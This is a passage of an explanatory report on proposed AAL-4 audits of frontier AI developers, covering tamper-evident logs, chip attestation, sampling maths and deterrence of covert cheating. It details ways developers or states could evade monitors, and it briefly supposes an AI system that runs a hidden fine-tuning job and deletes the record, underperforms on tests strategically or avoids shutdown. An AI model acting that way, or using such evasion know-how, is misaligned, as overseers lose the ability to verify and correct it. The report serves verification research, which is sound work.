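# AAL-4 audits of AI developers: verification by tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and chip inspection

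## What an AAL-4 audit is

An AAL-4 audit is a proposed form of outside inspection for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The auditors would watch a company continuously, with access to its models, staff and computer hardware, and would plan their checks assuming that the company may be trying to deceive them. AAL stands for AI Assurance Level, and AAL-4 is the highest of the four levels that Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-4 appears infeasible today, but they want research and pilot projects to start now so that it is ready if the risks require it.

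### Who proposed the levels and why

Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published the paper alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit he had co-founded the year before. Fortune covered both in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an audit firm. Its money comes from foundations, companies and individuals, including some current and former employees of frontier AI developers, and no donor provides a majority. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, have offered it credits for using their models. AVERI therefore campaigns for auditing as well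 as studying it, and has some ties to the companies its proposals would cover.

"Frontier AI" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available on a broad range of tests. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders use non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. Brundage's reason for using outsiders is that companies should not "check their own homework". He had also argued for third-party auditing in an earlier paper with many co-authors, which connected it to the danger of an AI arms race, in which each competitor cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to keep to a common standard.

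*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that self-assessment falls short because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own systems and have commercial motives to release them. Those motives can put pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign it off early. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in some models by testing them before release, and the developers then addressed those problems. According to Fortune, the EU's code of practice calls for developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. This is still much less access than auditors would have inside the data centers.

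The audit would cover the whole company, because a true finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and his co-authors call the mistake of judging the whole by a part an "abstraction error". For example, auditors may test a company's public chatbot thoroughly and find it well controlled, but never see a more capable model that the company runs internally with fewer restrictions. The company may also loosen a filter or add a new tool the week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when connected, and even if a public product is well defended, a thief may be able to copy its underlying model from a poorly defended server. Auditors therefore have to assess the company's risk profile, meaning the overall safety and security risks it poses, including those from models it uses only internally.

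### The computing behind a frontier model

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data, to give it a new skill or change its behavior. It can also remove a safeguard, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers.

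All of this runs mostly on accelerators, chips that do the large volumes of arithmetic AI needs. They are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply power, cooling and the high-speed cabling that lets many chips work on a single job. The same accelerators can often do both training and inference, so an inspector can count the chips in a building to learn how much work they could do, but will learn very little about what they are doing.

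Weights are also easy to move. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of someone carrying weights out of a data center on a USB stick, a small act that is hard to detect and has large consequences.

Several methods in later sections depend on cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a one-line memo to two terabytes of weights, into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

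A developer can use a hash to make a cryptographic commitment. For example, it could publish the hash of a model's weights on March 1 and keep the weights secret. In June, it lets auditors read the file in a secure room and compute the hash again. If the hashes match, the file is the one from March. A plain hash doesn't protect a secret that is easy to guess. An outsider could recover a committed chip count by hashing every number up to a million, which takes a laptop a few seconds. To prevent this, the developer combines the count with a long random number before hashing it, and reveals both later.

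A digital signature shows who vouched for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. A thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

Developers can combine these tools to keep records. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a framework that logs each update to a language model, such as a round of fine-tuning. Each log entry contains a cryptographic reference to the one before it, so an entry that is later altered no longer matches those that follow. But hashes and signatures protect a record only once it has been made, and they don't prevent a developer from recording a false chip count in the first place. AAL-4 therefore also calls for checks on the hardware and on the people who run it.

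### The four levels

The paper has gone through several versions. The wording quoted here comes from the text that carries the abstract of version 4.

AAL-1 is a short test of one system. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditors spend months on the company's practices as well as its systems, repeat a sample of its internal tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement in which auditors can examine any area of concern and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They would also track what all of the company's computing power was used for, a method called compute accounting, to look for undisclosed training runs.

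Access accumulates from one level to the next, while the list of things that auditors have to take on trust gets shorter.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks | One system through its programming interface; a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months or longer | Some internal model outputs; sample logs; records of compute allocation; safety documents; staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
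| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed logs and compute accounting; internal communications about safety and security | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware for testing, and sites at short notice | No wholly new evasion method, compromised chip supply chain or unknown flaw in the cryptography |

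An audit's level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how well the developer performed. An AAL-4 audit could establish with very high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

### Why AAL-3 would not satisfy a very skeptical party

An AAL-3 finding would be strong evidence for most purposes. Brundage and his co-authors expect auditors at that level to catch most concealment and corner-cutting, and also undisclosed major training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. In their sample finding, the auditors can see all major training runs and deployments continuously, and no hidden run exceeds an agreed size.

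A rival government reading this finding might limit its own AI program only if it is sure that the audited company has done the same. The finding depends on monitoring software that runs in data centers the company controls, and an engineer with sufficient access might alter the software to omit certain jobs. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended, and the paper acknowledges that they could miss very sophisticated deception involving compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties.

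The chips raise a similar difficulty. The methods that the paper lists for AAL-3 don't include physically examining the accelerators, so the auditors in effect trust that the hardware is what its maker says it is. If someone had altered the chips, during manufacture or afterwards, to misreport their activity, correctly functioning software would record the false reports and the accounts would appear to balance. A skeptical government could doubt the audit even without evidence of tampering, because the audit could not have ruled it out.

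### What AAL-4 adds

The paper defines AAL-4 as continuous verification, with no fixed term, by auditors who fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance. The auditors keep everything they had at AAL-3 and can also inspect the training data, model weights and deployment settings.

The company would keep tamper-evident logs across its infrastructure, so that auditors can detect later deletions and alterations. The tools that record a model's provenance (the code, data, computation and earlier weights it came from) would be open source. Their developers would supply a formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the software meets its written specification. Accelerators would provide hardware attestation, a signed statement of a chip's identity and the software it has loaded. Auditors would take apart a sample of the chips to look for tampering. Specialists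 would also attack the verification system, for example by trying to forge an attestation or run a model without leaving a record.

The organizational methods are closer to ordinary investigation. Auditors would read notes from meetings where safety and security decisions were made, visit facilities unannounced, and interview staff at short notice. Employees could collect a bounty for reporting theft or computing power that the company had not declared. A bounty can reveal things that technical monitoring may miss, such as an undeclared second data center, but only if someone who knows about it is willing to talk.

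Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company, so that one corrupt or careless team could not spoil the result. The paper also allows for a single lead auditor who coordinates subcontractors. The two descriptions are compatible, but a single lead would be a shared dependency, and a skeptical party would want to know who chose the lead and who could dismiss it. According to the paper, government involvement would probably also be necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Some auditors might need security clearances, and the teams might need members from more than one country.

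With all this in place, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, undisclosed "shadow" systems and selective disclosure. In the paper's sample AAL-4 finding, the auditors conclude from signed chip reports and cryptographic logs that the company kept to an agreed cap on computing power, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts".

The last clause of that finding is much harder to verify than the rest. Suppose a company has agreed to use no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in any one training run. It declares 20,000 accelerators, each of which manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 100 days they can do about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the cap. If the company used another 10,000 accelerators at an undeclared site for the same run, they would add about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and push the total over the cap, to roughly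 1.04 × 10²⁶, even though the logs from all 20,000 declared chips were accurate. To rule this out, the auditors need evidence about chips that the company has not declared.

A restriction on fine-tuning would be even harder to confirm. If forbidden fine-tuning took one thousandth of the computing used in the declared run, the same 20,000 accelerators could finish it in about two and a half hours. The year's total computing would not reveal it, so auditors would have to know what the chips were running almost hour by hour.

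*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges three things that could defeat even an AAL-4 audit: evasion techniques that the verification system's designers never thought of, a compromised hardware supply chain, and unknown vulnerabilities in the cryptographic tools. It also says auditors could detect the activities it lists only "to the extent verification infrastructure can detect such activities". This qualification is close to circular, and it means the strength of an AAL-4 audit depends on tools that engineers have yet to build or prove.

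The supply chain is an awkward item on the list, because destructive testing is meant to catch tampered chips. It is probably listed because dismantling a sample protects well against some kinds of tampering and poorly against others. If a company has modified a third of its chips, even a small sample will probably include one. But the auditors may find nothing wrong if someone has modified only three chips out of 20,000, or has put a subtle flaw in the original design so that every chip matches the blueprint.

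### What "treaty-grade" means

The paper says that AAL-4 would provide "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risk profile. The phrase comes from arms control, where each side must verify that the other is keeping an agreement, and a state that cheats can put large resources into hiding it. For AI, it means that the audit's conclusion should be reliable even if the audited party is well funded, highly motivated and looking for every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and his co-authors mainly have in mind an agreement between the United States and China on baseline standards for AI safety and security. They add that advances in AI could make such audits necessary even without a treaty, if the risks became too severe to tolerate significant uncertainty about them.

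Auditing has no established equivalent of AAL-4. Auditors in other industries give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Reasonable assurance is the stronger of the two, but it is not a guarantee. The paper acknowledges that "very high assurance" is "not well-defined in existing auditing literature" and presents the term as an attempt to connect that literature with work on verifying arms control agreements. It also calls its descriptions of the levels "preliminary sketches" and leaves more rigorous specifications to further policy analysis.

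The usual model for this kind of verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines accounts of declared nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Some of these methods suit AI fairly well, because accelerators are physical objects that inspectors can count. The same paper rates physical inspection of data centers as something governments could deploy now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Material accounting works poorly for model weights, however. Diverting uranium reduces the stock it came from, so the accounts can show a shortfall, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

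The paper does not specify how likely an AAL-4 audit must be to catch a violation, or how large a violation it may miss. In the invented case above, 10,000 undeclared accelerators broke the cap, but 5,000 would not have. Two governments that wanted treaty-grade confirmation would have to agree on both the likelihood and the size before anyone could judge whether a set of checks was good enough.

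## Stating the claims to be checked and the deception to be caught

A company's risk profile is too broad to confirm or refute directly. Auditors need narrower statements that specific evidence could disprove, and they need to know who might try to fake that evidence. Two governments can then discuss, for each statement, how likely the audit must be to catch a violation and how large a violation it is allowed to miss.

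### From four categories of risk to four claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts the risks into four categories. Intentional misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, such as launching cyberattacks, developing biological weapons or committing fraud. Unintended system behavior includes accidents, such as a system permanently deleting critical files, and loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system. Information security covers theft of and tampering with weights, research or customer data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that develop through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

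Brundage and his co-authors compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't do very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand analytical work to machines. The law covers less of the list. By their reading, the EU's code of practice covers social phenomena only in part, and two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover them at all.

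AAL-4's special tools mostly help auditors verify a company's claims, and are less useful for judging whether its practices are good enough. For example, auditors could use signed chip reports and tamper-evident logs to confirm that a chatbot ran with a certain filter switched on, but evaluators have to use other methods to study whether the filter protects a lonely teenager from harm.

A narrowly worded claim leaves room for abstraction errors, the mistake of judging the whole by a part. The paper lists four kinds. "Portfolio blindness" means missing a riskier system, such as a version fine-tuned for one customer and running in that customer's data center. "Configuration drift" means missing a later change of settings, such as one that sends some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. The other two are overlooking unsafe combinations of safe parts and overlooking weak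 security behind a well-defended product. According to the paper, thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies.

With these errors in mind, auditors could ask a developer to make four claims:

1. We have declared every training run above an agreed threshold.
2. The model in use is the one that evaluators tested, with its safeguards on.
3. We have done no prohibited fine-tuning.
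4. The model's weights have not left our sites.

Even if all four claims are true, the company may still be dangerous. They barely cover social harms, for instance, or the quality of the evaluators' tests. But each claim is specific enough that a single contrary fact would refute it.

### An invented developer

The remaining worked examples use an invented developer with 100,000 accelerators at three sites, with 50,000 at Site A, 30,000 at Site B and 20,000 at Site C. Each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day and 1.3 × 10²⁷ a year. The developer's main model has one trillion weights and takes up two terabytes. The developer has agreed to declare any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. All three sites together could complete that many operations in about 69 hours, and Site C alone could do so in about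 two weeks.

The claim about training runs needs a rule for counting operations. Suppose the developer trains a model for 9 × 10²⁴ operations, saves the weights, and continues a month later for another 9 × 10²⁴. Each session is below the threshold, but the resulting model has been trained for 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The agreement should add up all the training that contributed to a set of weights. It should also cover rented accelerators, or the developer could do its undeclared training in another company's data center.

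The claim about the model in use has to cover the settings and surrounding software as well as the weights, because a hash of the weights would stay the same if an engineer switched off a filter. It also has to cover internal use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Auditors could then check that the same code and weights run there during evaluation and in everyday use.

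How easily auditors can check the claim about fine-tuning depends on what "prohibited" means. If the rule bans fine-tuning on instructions for making biological weapons, they can look for such instructions in the training data. A rule against "making the model more dangerous" would require them to test every fine-tuned version, and they might still disagree about the results. One version of *Frontier AI Auditing* uses compliance with restrictions on fine-tuning as its sample AAL-4 finding, apparently in the hope that auditors will be able to confirm such a claim.

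Other researchers promise less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mostly analyze "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. A forbidden fine-tuning job could be far smaller. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that totals of computing power give too little information to catch covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each time a chip runs data through a model.

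The claim about weights has to allow for some copying, because a developer with three sites will copy its models between them. It has to mean that no copy has gone anywhere except by a listed transfer to a listed place. A violation of this claim is the hardest of the four to undo. The developer can stop an undeclared training run or delete an unauthorized model, but it can't recall a copy that a thief has taken abroad.

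### Which evidence bears on which claim

Baker and colleagues divide verification into smaller tasks. Auditors have to check that the company did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the company did nothing else with its known data centers, and that it has no hidden ones. The claims about training runs and fine-tuning depend heavily on the search for undeclared work, while the claim about the model in use depends more on whether the declarations are accurate.

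For these tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence: security features built into chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data-center cable. Auditors can also count chips, read logs and use recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the recorded work on other hardware to see whether the result matches. These methods are much more useful for checking some of the four claims than others.

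| Evidence | Training runs declared | Tested model in use, safeguards on | No prohibited fine-tuning | Weights still on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspection | Limits how much work the known sites could have done | Little | Little, because a few chips are enough | Little |
| Hardware attestation | Shows what software the chips loaded | Direct, if the signed report covers weights and settings | Direct, but only for chips that report | Indirect, if only approved chips can decrypt the weights |
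| Tamper-evident logs | Direct for recorded jobs | Direct for recorded changes | Direct for recorded jobs | Direct for recorded transfers |
| Recomputation | Tests whether declared runs happened as described | Tests whether the approved model produced sampled outputs | Can expose a job recorded under a false description | None |
| Network taps | Can expose chips working together on an undeclared job | Supplies a record for recomputation | Useful if the job sends traffic through the tap | Direct for cables, none for a portable drive |
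| Power meters and other sensors | Estimates the total work done | None | Weak, because measurement error can hide a small job | None |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Useful, because a large run involves many people | Useful if staff know about the change | Weak if few people know | Weak if few people know, though spies might find the copy |

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning is weak or covers only work that passed through a monitored chip or cable. Baker and colleagues similarly think that on-chip features and network taps might be able to verify rules on small-scale use of frontier models, but that sensors and personnel are unlikely to do so reliably.

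### Who might deceive the auditors

The developer's managers have the most ways to deceive auditors. They can leave a project out of the declarations, tell staff what to say in interviews and steer auditors toward the best-run teams. But they can't operate thousands of accelerators alone, and every engineer or technician who helps them is a possible witness. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

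A few insiders may deceive the managers as well as the auditors. If an engineer copies the weights and sells them, the managers will sign a false claim in good faith. The company has its own reasons to catch the thief, so its internal access records are more reliable evidence for the auditors here than when the managers are lying. The records are much less reliable if the engineer also administers them.

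A criminal case illustrates deception in the supply chain. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over AI servers allegedly sent to China in breach of export controls. The accused were a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager at its Taiwan office and a contractor. Prosecutors valued the technology at about $2.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

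Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, surveillance cameras filmed the contractor and another person unboxing fake servers. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to the fakes, which they then repackaged for inspection. Prosecutors say the same fakes later fooled an audit by the US Department of Commerce, when the real servers were long gone. The contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and faces trial on November 2, and that the sales manager is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant.

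An auditor who only read serial numbers at the invented developer's sites could make the same mistake. If 500 of the servers at Site C, each meant to hold eight accelerators, were empty boxes with genuine stickers, 4,000 accelerators could be running elsewhere, enough to pass the declaration threshold in about 72 days. The deceiver could also be a supplier that kept the real servers and delivered fakes, or delivered real servers with altered chips inside.

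Cankaya plans for a harder opponent, a government that colludes with all of its country's companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. Such a government could provide a secret site, order a chip maker to help and threaten potential whistleblowers. It could also build a replica of the auditors' monitoring system and practice against it in private until an attack works reliably. The attacker would still have to make the monitors produce false records that hold up under later checks, because the auditors would notice missing records if the monitors were switched off.

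Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could also split a large training run across several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so auditors may have to monitor fairly small sites. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to catch is the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as an influence campaign. The model, its weights and its training history could all be exactly as declared.

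AI systems inside the developer's network could falsify evidence without being told to. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts systems that resist human oversight among the risks auditors should examine, and it expects more capable systems to be more likely to perform badly on tests for strategic reasons. Suppose a model with control of the job scheduler starts a fine-tuning job and deletes the record of it. No employee would know about the job, so managers would honestly deny that it took place, and neither interviews nor a bounty would uncover it. The auditors would need technical records stored where the model could not change them.

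### When the risk of being caught is enough

An AAL-4 audit would probably never be practical if auditors had to make every one of these deceptions impossible. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) offers a less demanding goal. The paper is about secure computation, in which parties who distrust one another calculate something from their private data without revealing the data. For example, two banks might look for the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

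Cryptographers had usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the procedure but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A "malicious" party may do anything at all. Protecting against malicious parties gives stronger security than protecting against semi-honest ones, but it takes more computation and is often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell added a third kind, the covert adversary, who will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, which can't risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation.

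Their definition guarantees a minimum chance of catching cheating, but does not prevent it. The minimum is set by the deterrence factor, ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let someone cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p. For example, if ε is 0.5, a strategy that would work 80 percent of the time has at least a 40 percent chance of being detected.

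Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin describe a common way to catch cheating with a known probability in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*. The parties run the same procedure k times, open all but one randomly chosen run for inspection, and use the unopened run for the real calculation. Someone who tampers with one run escapes only if that run stays closed, so the chance of detection is 1 − 1/k, which is 50 percent with two runs and 90 percent with ten. An audit can use the same principle by choosing which records to check only after the developer has committed to all of them.

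Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements with a simple inequality. Cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × loss if caught > expected gain.

Suppose the invented developer would gain $1 billion from a hidden training run and lose $20 billion if the auditors exposed it. Any chance of detection above 5 percent should deter it. Cankaya argues that this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders. An open attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one has to succeed every time, so auditors can rely on random samples instead of checking everything.

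The 5 percent has to apply to the cheat's best option because, as Baker and colleagues note, a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to lead to exposure. If auditors have a 90 percent chance of spotting a false declaration, a 60 percent chance of spotting undeclared work at a known site and a 3 percent chance of finding a secret data center, the inequality should use 3 percent. A cheat might also split a violation into small pieces across several routes, which could make detection more or less likely.

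A further difference is that Aumann and Lindell can prove the value of ε for a given procedure, under stated mathematical assumptions, while auditors can only estimate the chance of finding a secret data center from trials and past cases. The developer's own estimate of that chance, rather than the auditors', influences its decision.

### Cheats who are harder to deter

The argument is weakest against someone who needs to succeed only once. Suppose random checks have a 1 percent chance each day of catching a violation in progress. A hidden run that lasts 100 days has a 63 percent chance of exposure if the daily checks are independent, but an afternoon of forbidden fine-tuning has only a 1 percent chance. With the same $1 billion gain and $20 billion loss, the expected loss from that afternoon is $200 million, so cheating pays. The 63 percent may also be too high, because if the cheat has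 found a reliable way to fool the check, perhaps by practicing on a replica, it will work on all 100 days.

It also matters whether the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a cheat whom the others detect learns nothing. They compare letting a detected cheat keep what it learned to letting bank robbers keep the money. Suppose the gain from cheating and the loss from being caught are both $10 billion. If the cheat also forfeits the gain when caught, cheating loses money on average whenever the chance of detection is above 50 percent. If the cheat keeps the gain, even certain detection only brings the result down to zero. Stolen weights and the research findings from a hidden run are both gains that the cheat keeps.

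Some cheaters have little to lose if caught. A company close to bankruptcy may not care about its reputation in two years, and a government that has already decided to leave an agreement may accept exposure if it comes late enough. An engineer who plans to move abroad with the weights may not mind who finds out afterwards. It's unclear what "loss if caught" would mean for an AI system, which has no reputation in the ordinary sense, although a system pursuing a goal might try to avoid shutdown or retraining.

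The size of the loss also depends on whether the auditors can convince anyone else. Damgård and colleagues explain that the original covert model guarantees only that the honest parties notice the cheating. The cryptographers Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed a stronger requirement, called public verifiability, that the honest parties also get a certificate outsiders can check. An AI auditor who finds a mismatch in confidential records may have nothing similar to publish, and the developer can blame a software fault. Cankaya worries that cheats will take more risks if they can pass off a violation as a malfunction, so it is important to distinguish false alarms from real ones.

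Where the threat of exposure is too weak to deter violations, auditors have to rely on physical obstacles and on detecting violations early enough to stop them. The AAL-4 standard in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that auditors should detect violations quickly, "before significant harm could occur". As a physical obstacle, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together efficiently.

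A limit on traffic leaving the site would slow theft in the same way. If the invented developer's Site A could send out only 10 megabytes per second, copying the two-terabyte model over the network would take about 56 hours, even if the thief used the entire connection. The delay might give the auditors time to notice and intervene, but the limit would not stop an engineer from carrying the model out on a portable drive.

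## Checking the chips: inventory, destructive testing and tamper-evident enclosures

Most of the other checks in an AAL-4 audit depend on the developer's accelerators being real and working as their maker says. The AAL-4 list in *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes destructive testing of hardware samples. Auditors need a reliable inventory, a random sample, a laboratory and a trustworthy chip design to compare the samples against. They also have to protect the remaining chips, because someone could alter them after the test.

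### Listing every chip

The developer would first declare each accelerator with its model, site, server and slot, and publish a hash of the list so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. Serial numbers help auditors find a chip but prove little about it. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of microSD memory cards that all had the same Kingston 2GB branding. Dissolving their black epoxy with strong acid revealed a great variety of chips inside.

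A secret stored inside the chip is a better way to identify it. The manufacturer can give each accelerator its own private key and publish the matching public key. An auditor then sends the accelerator a new random number, the accelerator signs the number, and the auditor checks the signature against the published keys.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip generate a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design, instead of storing the key permanently. For example, when a chip powers up, each cell of its SRAM, a fast type of memory, settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), generating the key this way makes it hard to scan passively, but an attacker with microscopic probes or a laser might still read it while the chip is using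 it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a PUF based on SRAM does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

An empty box at Site C could also pass the auditor's challenge, a random number, over the network to the real accelerator elsewhere and send back a valid signature. Auditors can make this much harder by disconnecting the server before they send the challenge, and they can confirm whether the accelerator is there by opening the server. If 500 of the invented developer's 12,500 servers are empty, opening 75 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty server, and does no damage.

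The inventory should identify each chip rather than the card it sits on, because chips can be moved to other cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. The auditors should also compare the inventory with the manufacturer's delivery records, because testing the listed chips won't reveal any that the developer left off. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to work better than searching for secret data centers.

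### Drawing the sample and moving it safely

If the developer can predict which chips the auditors will take, it can make sure those chips are clean. If the auditors choose alone, the developer may suspect them of picking a chip they have tampered with themselves. A joint draw avoids both problems. Each side picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the two sides reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them to select entries from the committed list. Neither side can steer the result, and a refusal to reveal a number counts as a failed check.

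The auditors then have to reach the selected slots before anyone can swap in clean spares. They could stop all hardware movements before the draw, have each selected chip sign a new challenge, photograph it, and lock it in a container that both sides seal. The developer would remove any storage drives first, so weights and customer data stay on site.

Huang warns of "evil courier" attacks, in which someone tampers with a device on its way to or from an inspection. An auditor has more reason to worry that a courier will swap an altered chip for a clean one. The laboratory should therefore power up each accelerator on arrival and challenge it again before dismantling it. A matching signature is good evidence that the chip is the one from the data center, unless someone has extracted its key.

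### How many chips to destroy

The size of the sample depends on how many altered chips the auditors are prepared to miss. Suppose the list has N chips, K of them altered, and the auditors take n at random. Each altered chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all K stay out is about

(1 − n/N)^K.

For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one altered chip, this must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

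n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)).

With 100,000 chips and 100 altered ones, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705, so the auditors need to sample about 2,950 chips. The formula is approximate, but an exact calculation here differs by only a chip or two.

The table applies it to the invented developer. The costs assume a round price of $30,000 per accelerator, since real prices vary with the model and the contract. The last column shows how long the altered chips, working together, would take to pass the developer's declaration threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

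| Altered chips among 100,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing one | Cost of destroyed chips | Time for the altered chips to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 30 | $0.9 million | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 300 | $9 million | 289 days |
| 100 | About 2,950 | $89 million | 8 years |
| 10 | About 25,900 | $777 million | 79 years |
| 1 | 95,000 | $2.9 billion | 790 years |

Even the sample of 300 might cost more than the rest of the audit, which Brundage and his co-authors roughly estimate at several million dollars a year, but it would be only 0.3 percent of the value of the developer's accelerators. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification that costs less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. By that standard, a sample of 300 is within the ideal limit, 2,950 is acceptable and 25,900 is too expensive.

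Deterrence may require less than a 95 percent chance of detection. In the earlier example of a cheat who would gain $1 billion and lose $20 billion if caught, any chance above 5 percent was enough. A sample of 300 chips has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of 100 altered chips, which should deter that cheat, but only a 3 percent chance of including at least one if ten are altered.

Auditors can improve their chance of finding altered chips, without destroying more chips, by spreading the sample across deliveries. Suppose the accelerators arrived in 50 deliveries of 2,000, and someone altered half the chips in one delivery. If auditors test six chips from each delivery, 300 in all, the chance that all six from the bad delivery are clean is 1 in 64. They would then catch the alteration 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a simple random draw of 300. If the altered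 chips are spread evenly over all the deliveries, this method does no worse than a simple random draw.

These figures assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it tests. If it recognizes only half of them, the sample has to grow from 300 to about 600. If it can't detect the alteration at all, even destroying all 100,000 chips would not reveal it.

### Taking a chip apart

A modern accelerator is a package containing one or more processor chips and stacks of memory, often on a shared base called an interposer that carries the connections between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that tampering could occur at these connections, so the laboratory should examine the whole package and the circuit board as well as the processor.

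Technicians open the package and separate the pieces. The processor consists of billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, under many layers of metal wiring. A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors but images only the exposed surface, so the technicians have to etch or polish away one layer, photograph the next, and repeat. They can instead grind through the silicon from behind, which exposes the transistors first. This takes less work, but images of the transistor layer alone wouldn't show whether someone had rerouted the wiring.

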